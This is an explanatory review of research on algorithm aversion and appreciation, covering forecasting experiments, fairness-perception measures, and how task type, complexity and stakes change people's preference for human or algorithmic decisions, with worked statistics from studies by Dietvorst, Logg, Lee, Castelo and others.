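# When People Prefer Human or Automated Decisions: How Task Type, Complexity and Stakes Change Algorithm Aversion

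## What algorithm aversion is and how it is measured

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rate an algorithm's decision or advice lower than a human's, or to use it less, when its quality is equal or better. Algorithm appreciation is a preference for the algorithm. Psychologists, computer scientists and legal scholars study both because computers now take part in decisions that people used to make alone, such as who gets a loan or a university place, or which defendants stay in jail before trial. In an automated decision, a computer system settles each case without a human deciding it. In a hybrid decision, an algorithm and a human both take part, as when a manager checks an algorithm's ranking of job applicants.

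Judgment researchers have long complained about resistance to algorithms. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and reported that statistical formulas outperformed human judges. Grove and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior and put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Logg, Minson and Moore recount in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that the experts affected by Meehl's results were skeptical, and that decades passed before anyone tested this mistrust in experiments. Their paper introduced the term "algorithm appreciation", four years after a 2015 paper introduced "algorithm aversion".

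### Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used "algorithm aversion" to mean people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. They defined an algorithm as any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting, including a simple statistical model.

In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast how successful the student had been, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15. A third saw their own forecasts and the model's side by side, and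 a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then moved on to ten paid forecasts, which earned them a dollar for each estimate within five percentiles of the truth. They had to choose once, for all ten, whether their own estimates or the model's would count.

The table shows the choices beside the confidence ratings that Dietvorst and colleagues collected on a scale from 1 to 5. *An example data analysis* recomputes the choices from the original data.

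| What participants saw first | Bet on the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 59 of 91 (65%) | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Betting on the model was the better choice in every group. Among people who saw both sets of practice forecasts, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and they missed by 27. Even so, seeing the model's errors cut the share of people who bet on it from about two thirds to a quarter, while seeing their own larger errors hardly changed people's willingness to bet on themselves. The effect was weaker but still present when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice the model's. It also held when people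 chose between the model and a stranger. More people bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, which suggests that some of the aversion is attachment to one's own judgment, though Dietvorst and colleagues are cautious about comparing separate experiments.

In the control group, which had no experience of either forecaster, 65% of participants preferred the model. The finding is therefore limited to how quickly people lose confidence in an algorithm once they see it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers cite the paper as proof of a general distrust, which it did not find. The term is still used broadly. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), for example, defines aversion as a tendency, conscious or unconscious, to resist relying on algorithms even when they outperform human judgment, and adds that such attitudes depend on context.

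### Giving an algorithm's advice more weight

People discount advice from almost anyone. If an experiment only compares an algorithm's advice with the participant's own opinion, researchers cannot tell whether participants who ignore it are rejecting the algorithm or advice in general. Logg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all participants identical advice and changing only its stated source.

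In their Experiment 1A, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. An accurate final guess entered them in a raffle for $10. Some participants read that the figure was the average estimate of people in a past experiment, others that an algorithm had calculated it from such people's estimates. In truth it was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and a very good one, since the man weighed 164 pounds. The outcome was the weight on advice, or how far each person moved toward the figure:

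weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

If someone first guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and changes the guess to 153, they have moved 10 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it.

Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the answers (about 0.36) gives a Cohen's d of 0.42. This measure lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, and Logg and colleagues count 0.4 as a medium-sized effect. They also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the outcome of a related experiment on romantic attraction. On average, the researchers expected participants to give the human advice 0.14 more weight,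 but participants gave the algorithm's advice 0.11 more.

Appreciation of algorithms had limits. In a later experiment with the airline task, in which participants received no feedback about accuracy, 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Seventy national security professionals, whose work involves forecasting, heavily discounted advice from both algorithms and people, which made their estimates less accurate.

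The two papers conflict much less than their titles do. Neither found a general preference for humans among people who had not yet seen the algorithm make mistakes. The papers differ in whether participants saw errors, whether the human alternative was usually oneself or somebody else, and whether participants made an all-or-nothing choice or adjusted an estimate. In both papers, the human alternative was the participant's own estimate, another participant's or, in some of the 2019 experiments, the average of many people's. It was never the judgment of a professional such as a doctor or a judge, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would prefer an algorithm to a professional.

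Both terms also predate the AI assistants that people use now. In 2015 the algorithm was a statistical model, and in some of the 2019 experiments it was represented only by a single word on a screen. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) still uses both terms but observes that studies of trust in AI advice have limited the advice to formats such as yes-or-no cues and fixed text. An open conversation gives people more evidence of an adviser's competence, but it also gives the adviser more room to use rhetoric.

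### Fairness, trust, weight and choice

When people bet on a forecast or revise a guess, researchers can observe their behavior and compare it with a right answer. Much of the research on automated decisions instead measures perceived fairness, which is how fair people say a decision is. This is different from whether the decision meets a formal standard, such as equal error rates for different groups.

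*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39 empirical studies, distinguishes distributive fairness, which concerns who gets what, from procedural fairness, which some authors call procedural justice. Procedural fairness concerns how the decision was made, including whether the rules apply consistently and someone can reverse a mistake. A rejected applicant can think the result wrong and the procedure fair, or the reverse. Kaibel and colleagues (2019), whose study is in the review, measured two aspects of procedural fairness and found that participants rated algorithms higher for consistency and humans higher for personableness, a difference that a single question about fairness would have hidden.

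Starke and colleagues counted seven studies that measured perceived fairness with a single question, such as how fair the decision seemed, and 16 that adapted scales written for human decision-makers. They found no validated scale that measured several dimensions of fairness for algorithmic decisions. Two studies can report opposite results for "fairness" because their questions measured different things.

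*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. People may accept advice while having reservations about the system that produced it. The reverse also happens. In the last row of the table above, people who had seen both sets of forecasts were about equally confident in the model and in themselves, but 77% bet on themselves. The confidence ratings alone would have shown no aversion in that group.

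In the forecasting studies, preferring the human is an error that costs the participant money. But when people rate a human judge as fairer than a computer, there is no payoff by which to judge them wrong. They may value being heard by a person for its own sake, or they may suspect that the computer misses something. For fairness ratings, "aversion" therefore means only that people prefer the human and doesn't imply a mistake.

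Who does the rating also matters. The participants in the admissions study were users of advice, with an interest in accurate forecasts. The study did not ask for the views of the applicants, who were the people being decided about. Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese observe in *Who is the fairest of them all?* (2020) that research on trust in automation had mostly studied people as operators of a system, and much less as subjects of its decisions. *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* studied people as subjects. In its four online studies, people in the role of job applicants rated algorithm-driven recruitment as less fair than recruitment by humans alone or by humans with an algorithm's help. An employer using the same software might care mainly about whether it picks good staff, so a finding about users needs a separate test before it is applied to the subjects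 of decisions.

### Vignettes, gaps and moderators

Researchers can rarely assign real court cases or job applications to a computer at random, so most of the fairness evidence in the following sections comes from vignette experiments, in which people rate a short written scenario and researchers randomly vary one detail of it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, wrote scenarios about predictive policing, school admissions and matching refugees to places, and varied how much of the decision a human made, in four steps from full human discretion to full automation. Because participants are assigned to versions at random, any difference in average ratings beyond sampling error comes from the varied detail. These experiments are less realistic than studies of real decisions, because participants only imagine the decision and have nothing to lose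 from it.

The basic quantity in such a study is the algorithm-human gap:

gap = average rating of the algorithm − average rating of the human

A negative gap means aversion and a positive gap means appreciation, though some authors subtract the other way. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), which uses AI language models as raters instead of people, subtracts the algorithm's trust score from the human's, so a positive number there means aversion.

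A moderator is a feature of the situation that changes the size or direction of the gap. Measuring its effect takes two gaps:

moderation = gap in one kind of task − gap in the other

Suppose people rate fairness from 1 to 7. For parking fines they give the algorithm 5 and the human 4, a gap of +1. For child custody they give the algorithm 3 and the human 5, a gap of −2. The moderation is 1 − (−2) = 3 points. (The numbers are invented.)

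Task type moderates algorithm aversion when the gap between ratings of the algorithm and ratings of the human differs across tasks. People may rate the algorithm lower for custody than for fines without any moderation, because they might also rate the human lower by the same amount, which would leave the gap unchanged. Moderation can occur even if people prefer the human in both tasks, as when the gaps are −1 and −3, a difference of 2 points. The gap can also change because ratings of the human change while ratings of the algorithm stay the same.

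Moderation is also harder to detect than a single gap. A gap is the difference between two averages, while moderation is estimated from four, so the moderation estimate has twice the sampling variance when groups are equally large and ratings equally scattered. Measuring moderation as precisely as a single gap therefore requires twice as many groups, each twice as large, for four times the participants. A small study can easily find a clear gap in one task and no clear gap in another without showing that the two gaps differ.

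### Why researchers turned to context

By 2021, a review by Starke and colleagues had found fourteen studies comparing how fair people consider human and algorithmic decisions, but the results were too contradictory to support a general answer. Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) found that people saw both the procedure and the outcome of university admissions as fairer when an algorithm made the decisions. Other studies found that people saw human decisions as fairer in criminal justice, hiring and the division of tasks within a group, and two found no significant difference. The published version of the review, by Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2022), covers 58 studies and still reports that concepts and measures vary widely and that samples come almost exclusively from Western democracies.

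The best-known result favoring algorithms comes from a survey of 958 Dutch adults by Helberger and colleagues. They asked who would "make a fairer decision: a human or artificial intelligence/computer", and requested a reason and an example. Coders then sorted the written answers. The usually cited figures cover only the 669 people who gave a usable answer, of whom 54% expected AI to decide more fairly and 33% expected a human to. When the 289 people who gave an unclear answer or none are included, the shares fall to 38% for AI and 23% for a human.

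The question also didn't specify a decision, so each respondent had to imagine one. The same percentage could include someone thinking of speeding fines and someone thinking of a murder trial. Some respondents noticed this problem. 57 of them said that it depends on the circumstances, and one respondent assigned emotional decisions to people and technical ones to computers. Emotion was the most common theme, appearing in about a quarter of all responses. Among those who clearly took a side, 22% preferred AI because it has no feelings and 9% preferred humans because they do. If people see emotion as a flaw in some settings and a virtue in others, an average across unspecified decisions will depend heavily on which settings they have in mind.

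Starke and colleagues concluded that perceptions of fairness depend heavily on context, and they pointed to experiments that vary the decision itself. Lee (2018) compared mechanical-skill tasks, which people think mainly require processing quantitative data, with human-skill tasks, which they think require intuition, subjective judgment or social understanding. *In AI we trust?*, by Araujo and colleagues, varied the stakes, meaning how much a decision matters to those it affects. Other authors call this impact, importance or gravity. Nagtegaal (2021) varied complexity, the degree to which a decision involves many considerations that are hard to quantify or that require discretion. Complexity differs from difficulty, which is how hard it is to find the correct answer to a question that has one. Guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph is difficult but not complex, because the correct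 answer can be measured with a scale.

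## Mechanical tasks compared with tasks thought to need human skills

The distinction between mechanical and human skills comes from an experiment on workplace management. Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018) compared people's reactions to four decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. Lee collected the answers in September 2016. Starke and colleagues call the study seminal, and later researchers have reused its scenarios.

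Lee started from the idea that explicit knowledge, such as a rule for when to replace a machine part, is much easier to program into a computer than know-how learned on the job. Human-skill tasks seemed to rely on such know-how, so she expected people to judge algorithms differently on them than on mechanical tasks. Her two categories depend on what people believe about computers, so a task can move from one to the other even if the work itself doesn't change.

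### Four scenarios and a pilot

Both mechanical-skill scenarios involve allocating work. In a factory, the decision-maker assigns employees to check machine components, using data on how often each component has broken down, and tells a worker, Chris, to check one of them. In a coffee shop, the decision-maker staffs each hour according to the predicted number of customers, and calls Riley in with a few hours' notice.

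The human-skill scenarios involved judging people. At a technology company, the decision-maker reads the resumes and personal statements of thousands of applicants, including Alex, and picks the best for interviews. At a call center, the decision-maker evaluates Jayln from the content and tone of recorded calls.

To check this sorting, Lee ran a pilot in which 21 people read the general description of all four tasks and rated who would perform each one better, where 1 meant the algorithm, 2 meant both equally well and 3 meant the human manager. Work assignment averaged 1.4, scheduling 1.65, hiring 2.5 and evaluation 2.9. The group favored the algorithm for the first two tasks and, more strongly on average, the manager for the other two.

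For the main experiment, 321 people responded through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Lee kept 228 of them, all in the United States, after removing people who failed attention checks, rushed or were ineligible. Each participant read one scenario in which either a human or an algorithm made the decision. There were eight groups, averaging 28.5 people. The algorithm groups first read a definition stating that the algorithm decided without human intervention, so the experiment did not test decisions made by humans and algorithms together.

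Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the manager's or algorithm's action was to the worker, and how much they trusted that manager or algorithm to make good decisions of that kind. They also judged how much the decision would make the worker feel happy, joyful, proud, disappointed, angry and frustrated. Lee combined these six answers into one score, with higher scores meaning more positive feelings. Participants also explained each rating in their own words.

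The table shows the results beside the pilot scores. Each gap is the algorithm's average minus the manager's.

| Task | Pilot score | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Fairness gap | Trust gap | Emotion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work assignment | 1.40 | 6.21 | 5.90 | −0.31 | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| Scheduling | 1.65 | 3.96 | 3.61 | −0.35 | −0.37 | −0.21 |
| Hiring | 2.50 | 5.78 | 4.20 | −1.58 | −1.82 | −0.80 |
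| Evaluation | 2.90 | 6.11 | 3.39 | −2.72 | −2.52 | −1.16 |

None of the gaps in the first two rows is statistically significant, and all of those in the last two are. The fairness gaps for hiring and evaluation are very large for this kind of research, with Cohen's d values of roughly 1.2 and 2.4, compared with the 0.42 that Logg and colleagues found for advice about a stranger's weight.

### How much the task changed the gap

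The average fairness gap was −0.33 on the mechanical-skill tasks and −2.15 on the human-skill tasks. The moderation is the difference between them:

moderation = −2.15 − (−0.33) = −1.82

Lee reports standard errors between 0.20 and 0.33 for the eight averages. Because each type of task has two equally weighted scenarios, the standard error of the moderation is half the square root of the sum of the eight squared standard errors, or about 0.36. The 95% interval is about −2.5 to −1.1, so chance is a very poor explanation of the result for these four scenarios.

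The algorithm's average fairness rating was 0.96 points lower for the human-skill tasks than for the mechanical-skill tasks, and the manager's was 0.86 points higher. The manager's rise is due to the coffee shop, where people disliked the short notice and rated both decision-makers low. If work assignment alone represents the mechanical-skill tasks, the moderation is still about −1.8, but all of it comes from the algorithm's lower ratings.

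Participants rated the scheduling algorithm that called Riley in at short notice (3.61) as less fair than the algorithm that screened job applicants (4.20). An employer who looked only at the gap between ratings of human and algorithmic decisions would learn little about which software would draw complaints about unfairness.

Lee's data show that aversion to the algorithm was much weaker on the mechanical-skill tasks, but they can't establish that it was absent. The results are often summarized as equal fairness, including by Lee and by Starke and colleagues, but those four groups included only about 108 people. The 95% interval for the average gap runs from roughly −0.9 to +0.2, which is compatible with a moderate aversion to the algorithm, no gap, or a slight preference for it.

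### A failed prediction and the reasons people gave

Lee had predicted the opposite for fairness, expecting people to see the algorithm as fairer than a manager on the human-skill tasks and no fairer on the mechanical ones. She reasoned that managers have more room for favoritism when they hire or evaluate people than when they assign maintenance work, while an algorithm follows the same procedure every time. She was right about trust, having expected people to doubt that algorithms could do human-skill tasks at all. She also predicted that algorithms would provoke weaker emotions, because people see no intention behind their decisions, but participants expected workers to feel worse about the algorithm's decision than about a manager's on the human-skill tasks.

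The written answers help explain why the fairness prediction was wrong. Participants described algorithms as consistent and unbiased, as Lee had assumed. One wrote of the factory algorithm, "The algorithm is merely following a set of instructions. It has no bias." But only a minority said this about hiring and evaluation, where most wrote that an algorithm would search for keywords, miss qualities that are hard to quantify, or misread tone of voice. They seem to have thought that applying the same rule to everyone is unfair if the rule overlooks what matters about a person, an idea that Newman and colleagues (2020) later tested directly.

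When the decision-maker was a manager, participants usually cited authority. They wrote that assigning, hiring and evaluating are a manager's job, and that somebody in that position is presumably qualified. They also judged managers more leniently than algorithms. In the factory scenario, some did not fully trust the algorithm because it might have glitches or biased programming, but nobody mentioned that a manager might make a mistake. A few participants acknowledged that a hiring manager could overlook Alex and still called the process fair.

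The emotional answers were partly about respect. Several participants thought being evaluated by a machine would demean the worker, and one wrote that Alex "would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine." Others mentioned the pride a worker might take in being chosen by a manager, which an algorithm could not provide. If these answers reflect what drove the ratings, better software would remove only some of the objections. Lee drew a similar conclusion, and added that people might instead come to see such jobs as more mechanical and think less of them.

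### What four scenarios can support

The standard error of 0.36 reflects the limited number of people Lee sampled. It treats the four scenarios as fixed, although the usual conclusion is about mechanical-skill and human-skill tasks in general, and Lee tested only two of each. Tasks within a category can vary a good deal, since the two human-skill gaps differ by 1.14 points, more than twice the standard error of that difference. Treating the four gaps as a sample of possible tasks raises the standard error of the moderation to about 0.57. Because two tasks per type are too few to estimate this variation well, the 95% interval also widens, to between about −4.3 and +0.6, which includes zero. The experiment is strong evidence about factory assignments, coffee-shop shifts, resume screening and call evaluation, but only suggestive evidence about the two categories.

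The pilot also creates a problem for the trust result. Lee confirmed the categories by asking who would perform each task better, then asked other people how much they trusted the manager or the algorithm to make good decisions. These questions are nearly the same, so finding more trust in humans on tasks that people expect humans to do better comes close to repeating the pilot. The fairness result is more informative, because people could have expected a manager to evaluate calls more skillfully and still have considered the algorithm fairer, as Lee predicted.

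Even so, the pilot established only that people expected humans to do better. It did not establish why. The label "human-skill" attributes this to intuition and social understanding, but the two pairs of scenarios differ in other ways:

- The mechanical-skill scenarios describe the allocation of work, and the human-skill scenarios describe a judgment of a person's worth.
- The factory and coffee-shop texts mention relevant data, such as past breakdowns and predicted customer numbers. The hiring text does not say what makes an applicant good.
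- Hiring and evaluation probably matter more to a person's career than one maintenance job or one shift.
- Chris and Riley learn what the decision is, whereas participants never find out whether Alex gets an interview or how Jayln scores.

Any of these could widen the gap, alone or together. Lee acknowledged that because her tasks came from real workplaces, she could not fully control their characteristics. Castelo and colleagues (2019) isolated one possible cause, how objective a task seems.

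The more people in the pilot expected the human to do better at a task, the more the human was favored on fairness. All four tasks fall in the same order on both measures. This suggests a more modest reading, in which tasks need not divide into two kinds and may differ only in how well people expect a human to do them compared with an algorithm. Four tasks are too few to establish such a relationship, but a two-category design could not have distinguished it from a sharp divide either.

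### Tests across more personnel decisions

Bankins and colleagues (2022) later tested more tasks, writing scenarios for six personnel functions: recruitment, training, performance management, work allocation, promotion and firing. In each scenario, either a manager or an AI algorithm made a decision that was good or bad for the employee. The final sample was 446 working adults in North America, who imagined they were employees of a fictitious firm. Each rated up to three scenarios, giving 1,059 responses.

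The main outcome was interactional justice, or how far people feel they were treated with dignity and respect. Lee's question measured a different part of fairness. Participants also rated their trust, how appropriate the decision-maker was for the role, and how dehumanizing the treatment felt.

| Outcome (scale) | Manager, good news | AI, good news | Manager, bad news | AI, bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
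| Dignity and respect (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.29 | 3.06 | 2.92 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.31 | 2.98 | 2.72 |
| Appropriateness (1–7) | 5.49 | 4.41 | 4.55 | 3.54 |
| Dehumanization (1–5) | 2.53 | 3.42 | 3.05 | 3.62 |

People preferred the manager on every comparison except felt respect after bad news, where the difference was not significant. But they reported more respect and trust after an AI's good news than after a manager's bad news. Although the scenarios gave the same information in every case, people's explanations tended to praise the decision as based on data after good news, and were more likely to call the data flawed, irrelevant or incomplete after bad news.

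Lee's scheduling scenario was the only one of her four with a plainly unwelcome decision. In the 2022 study, the respect gap was −0.59 after good news and −0.14 after bad news. If fairness ratings behave similarly, the fairness gap in the coffee shop scenario may have been small partly because Riley got bad news, and not only because scheduling seems mechanical. The other measures support this idea less, since the trust gap shrank only from −0.47 to −0.26 and the appropriateness gap hardly changed.

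Bankins and colleagues found no significant differences among the six functions on any outcome. They concluded that people's views of AI decisions were consistent across types of personnel decision, in contrast to Lee's result. The test they describe doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They grouped the responses by function and compared the groups' ratings, which shows whether people rate, say, firing lower than training overall. Testing whether the function changes how people rate AI relative to humans requires comparing the gap between AI and human ratings across functions. In Lee's data, fairness averaged over both decision-makers was 4.99 for hiring and 4.75 for evaluation, a difference well within sampling error, but the gaps between algorithm and human ratings were −1.58 and −2.72.

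The scenarios may also have made the functions more alike than they are in practice. Each listed three objective pieces of information behind the decision, such as sales figures, and one subjective piece, such as a contribution to team spirit. Lee's tasks seemed to need different kinds of information. If that difference produces the moderation, giving every function the same mix of information would weaken the effect.

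### A result in the other direction

Pomrehn and Wehner, in *Employee Affective Reactions to Algorithmic Management* (2025), reported that they could not replicate Lee's findings. They adapted her scenarios for work allocation and performance evaluation and added one about choosing who receives training. They classed allocation as mechanical and the other two as requiring more human skill. Each of 354 German employees read one version, with either a human or an algorithm deciding and with more or less detail about how the decision was made.

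They measured three reactions on five-point scales: concern about privacy, how creepy the situation felt, and the opportunity to perform, meaning the chance to demonstrate one's knowledge and abilities. On the last of these, the type of task did change the gap, but in the unexpected direction. In the scenarios with little detail, their regression implies these gaps:

| Task | Expected skill | Gap in opportunity to perform |
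|---|---|---|
| Work allocation | Mechanical | −1.24 |
| Performance evaluation | Human | −0.79 |
| Training allocation | Human | −0.30 |

The algorithm was at its greatest disadvantage on the supposedly mechanical task. The disadvantage was clearly larger than for training, by 0.94 points (standard error 0.23), but the difference from evaluation was only just significant (p = 0.049). Pomrehn and Wehner had predicted larger disadvantages for training and evaluation. They list their predictions about this outcome as supported because the interactions are significant, but call the results surprising in their discussion.

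Much of the reversal comes from how people rated the human manager. They rated the manager about half a point higher for allocation than for evaluation, but gave the algorithm almost the same low rating for both. Training was different, since the algorithm's rating was also about half a point higher for training than for allocation.

The other two outcomes, creepiness and privacy, support neither pattern. Participants found the algorithm creepier than the manager, but the task didn't significantly change that gap. They found training and evaluation decisions much creepier than work allocation even when a human made them. Pomrehn and Wehner report no significant difference in privacy between the algorithm and the manager in any analysis.

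Pomrehn and Wehner offer several explanations. German employees may associate work allocation with a good relationship to their supervisor, which would make it a human-skill task for them. AI is already common in online learning, so an algorithm that assigns training may seem familiar. ChatGPT had also appeared since Lee's experiment. The researchers did not ask participants whether a human or an algorithm would perform each task better, so the data can't separate these explanations or show whether the theory failed or the tasks were in the wrong categories.

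Pomrehn and Wehner also measured a different outcome than Lee did. They chose the opportunity to perform because earlier research found that it predicts perceived fairness, but it is not itself a fairness rating. Someone may feel that a scheduling program gives them no chance to show their abilities and still think its schedule is fair. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that Lee's sorting of tasks does not predict every reaction to algorithms, but much weaker evidence against her fairness result.

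### When an algorithm actually evaluates people

Participants in all three experiments imagined a decision. Lee pointed to a contrasting laboratory study, by Lee and Baykal (2017), in which participants dealt with a real division of tasks. They judged the algorithm's division less fair than a human one, even though dividing tasks resembles Lee's factory scenario more than her hiring scenario.

Lee's fairness gap was largest for evaluations, and more recent experiments have tested real ones. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people repeatedly tried to make an iron pickaxe in a customized version of the video game Minecraft. After each attempt, a manager rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker rated how fair that evaluation was. The human managers were participants who had performed especially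 well in training. One AI manager applied principles that people had defined, based on how quickly the worker advanced through the steps to the pickaxe.

That AI gave the top rating 1% of the time, compared with 46% for the human managers, and its evaluations reduced wages by 40%, but workers did not rate it as significantly less fair. Workers did rate a second AI manager as less fair than the humans, by 0.41 on the study's regression scale (95% interval 0.11 to 0.70). This second AI also gave the bottom rating 47% of the time, about twice as often as the human managers and four times as often as the first AI. Workers could therefore have rated it as less fair because it was harsh, without also objecting to being evaluated by AI.

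The researchers think workers tolerated the first AI because they had a muted emotional response to its evaluations. Lee predicted something similar about emotion in 2016 but did not find it when people imagined how Jayln would feel.

In another experiment, reported in *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers* (2026), teams of three worked under a human or AI manager who chose the best performer for an extra award. Participants initially showed no strong preference for either type of manager, but their perceptions changed notably with experience.

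Neither experiment compared evaluation with a mechanical-skill task, so neither tested whether the type of task changes aversion. They show that judging workers is not enough to produce the large aversion in Lee's call-center scenario. The experiments and Lee's scenario all involve evaluating workers, but people may think the evaluations need quite different skills, because progress toward a pickaxe is easy to count while the tone of a phone call requires interpretation.

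*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) also gives reason for caution about sorting decisions by type. It combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that, on average, people reacted more negatively to algorithmic decisions, including on fairness and trust. The researchers examined task type as a possible moderator, but the moderators they highlight are the type of interaction and the extent of the decision. However, a broad classification of tasks could miss an effect of expected skill if it grouped the pickaxe and the phone call together under "evaluation".

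## Subjective tasks compared with objective ones

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) proposed that people resist algorithms more when a task seems subjective. They called a task objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and depends on opinion or intuition. Lee had compared four workplace decisions, whereas Castelo and colleagues studied tasks ranging from flying a plane to recommending music, in four online studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000.

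### A ranking of 26 tasks

In their first study, participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they would trust a human expert or an algorithm with each of 26 tasks. Some people rated the human and others the algorithm, so nobody compared the two directly. The researchers also ranked the tasks by how objective they seemed to people. The table divides this ranking into thirds and runs from the most objective task at the top left to the most subjective at the bottom right. It follows the version in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, which adds a forecasting task from Dietvorst and colleagues, for a total of 27.

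| Most objective | Middle | Most subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating air traffic | Predicting weather | Playing a piano |
| Piloting a plane | Scheduling events | Writing a news article |
| Diagnosing a disease | Predicting stocks | Predicting recidivism |
| Giving directions | Predicting an election | Composing a song |
| Analyzing data | Buying stocks | Predicting how funny a joke is |
| Driving a subway | Recommending a marketing strategy | Recommending a gift |
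| Driving a truck | Predicting student performance | Recommending a romantic partner |
| Driving a car | Predicting employee performance | Recommending a movie |
| Recommending disease treatment | Hiring and firing employees | Recommending music |

Participants trusted the human more on 20 of the 26 original tasks (77%). That share depends on which tasks the researchers chose, and it might have been lower if the list had included more clerical work. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), a summary for marketing managers, Castelo and colleagues report that people thought algorithms were better than human experts at analyzing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring and recommending romantic partners.

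The ranking can't show that objectivity causes trust, because the tasks at the top also differ from those at the bottom in other ways, such as familiarity. People already follow directions from their phones, and Castelo and colleagues found that people rely more on algorithms they have used before. Stakes are a less likely explanation. The most objective third of the list includes flying, driving and medicine, where a mistake can kill someone, while most of the last third is entertainment. The researchers also found that people trust algorithms less when the consequences are serious, so differences in stakes probably made the link between objectivity and trust look weaker than it is.

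### Advertisements for dating and financial advice

To see whether people would act on these attitudes, Castelo and colleagues placed four ads on Facebook, two for financial advice and two for dating advice. In each pair, one ad offered a human adviser and the other an algorithm. The table shows the share of people who clicked each ad.

| Advice | Human adviser | Algorithm | Gap (percentage points) |
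|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 1.8% | 1.6% | −0.2 |
| Dating | 2.1% | 0.5% | −1.6 |

The two gaps differ by 1.4 percentage points. The lower click rate for the dating algorithm accounts for 1.1 points of that difference, and the slightly higher rate for the human dating adviser accounts for the rest. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since even if only 5,000 people had seen each ad, it would be about four times its standard error.

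The result is useful because the people who saw the ads did not know they were in a study. However, advertising platforms often direct each ad toward users who seem likely to respond, so different kinds of people may have seen the four ads. Also, a click shows interest in an offer, not a decision to follow the advice. The study compares only one subjective task with one fairly objective task, buying stocks, which is in the middle of the ranking, so it did not test the extremes.

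Gabi Schaap, a communication scientist at Radboud University, and colleagues later studied the same two subjects and found less resistance to algorithms. More than 1,000 people read scenarios about online dating and stock-market shares and said whether they would leave the decision to a human or an algorithm. According to AIhub's *benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023), people were quite open to the algorithm if they believed it would benefit them. In three further experiments with 841 participants, the team again found limited evidence that people avoid algorithms by default. Participants weighed the expected benefit against how much control they kept, and they struck a different balance in finance than in romance.

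An ad for dating advice gives no success rate, so readers have to guess how well the algorithm works. Stating the benefit removes some of the guesswork, which may explain why Schaap's participants were more willing. But Castelo and colleagues found that evidence that an algorithm performs better persuades people less when the task seems subjective, perhaps because they doubt that anyone can measure success at such a task.

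### Describing the same task differently

Castelo and colleagues also changed how objective a task seemed while keeping the task the same. In one experiment, participants considered relying on an algorithm to predict the future value of a stock index. Some read that stock prices depend on objective numerical indicators, while others read that feelings and intuition drive prices. The researchers separately varied how human-like algorithms seemed by having some participants read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions.

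| Description of the task | Reliance, low human-likeness | Reliance, high human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Subjective | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Describing the task as subjective nearly halved participants' reliance on an algorithm that seemed less human-like, but made almost no difference when they had read about algorithms' artistic and emotional abilities.

Unlike the ranking of 26 tasks, this experiment can identify a cause. Everyone judged the same task, so familiarity with it and the consequences of a mistake could not explain the difference. Prices driven by feelings may simply sound harder to predict, which would be an effect of difficulty. The second column makes that less plausible, since reading that algorithms can compose music does not make stock prices more predictable. The reading did not simply impress people with algorithms in general, because reliance on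 the objective version did not rise. The pattern fits the researchers' explanation that people think algorithms lack the emotional and intuitive abilities that subjective tasks seem to need.

These figures measure only reliance on the algorithm. People might also trust a human forecaster less after reading that feelings drive the market, in which case the gap between algorithm and human would change less than the table suggests.

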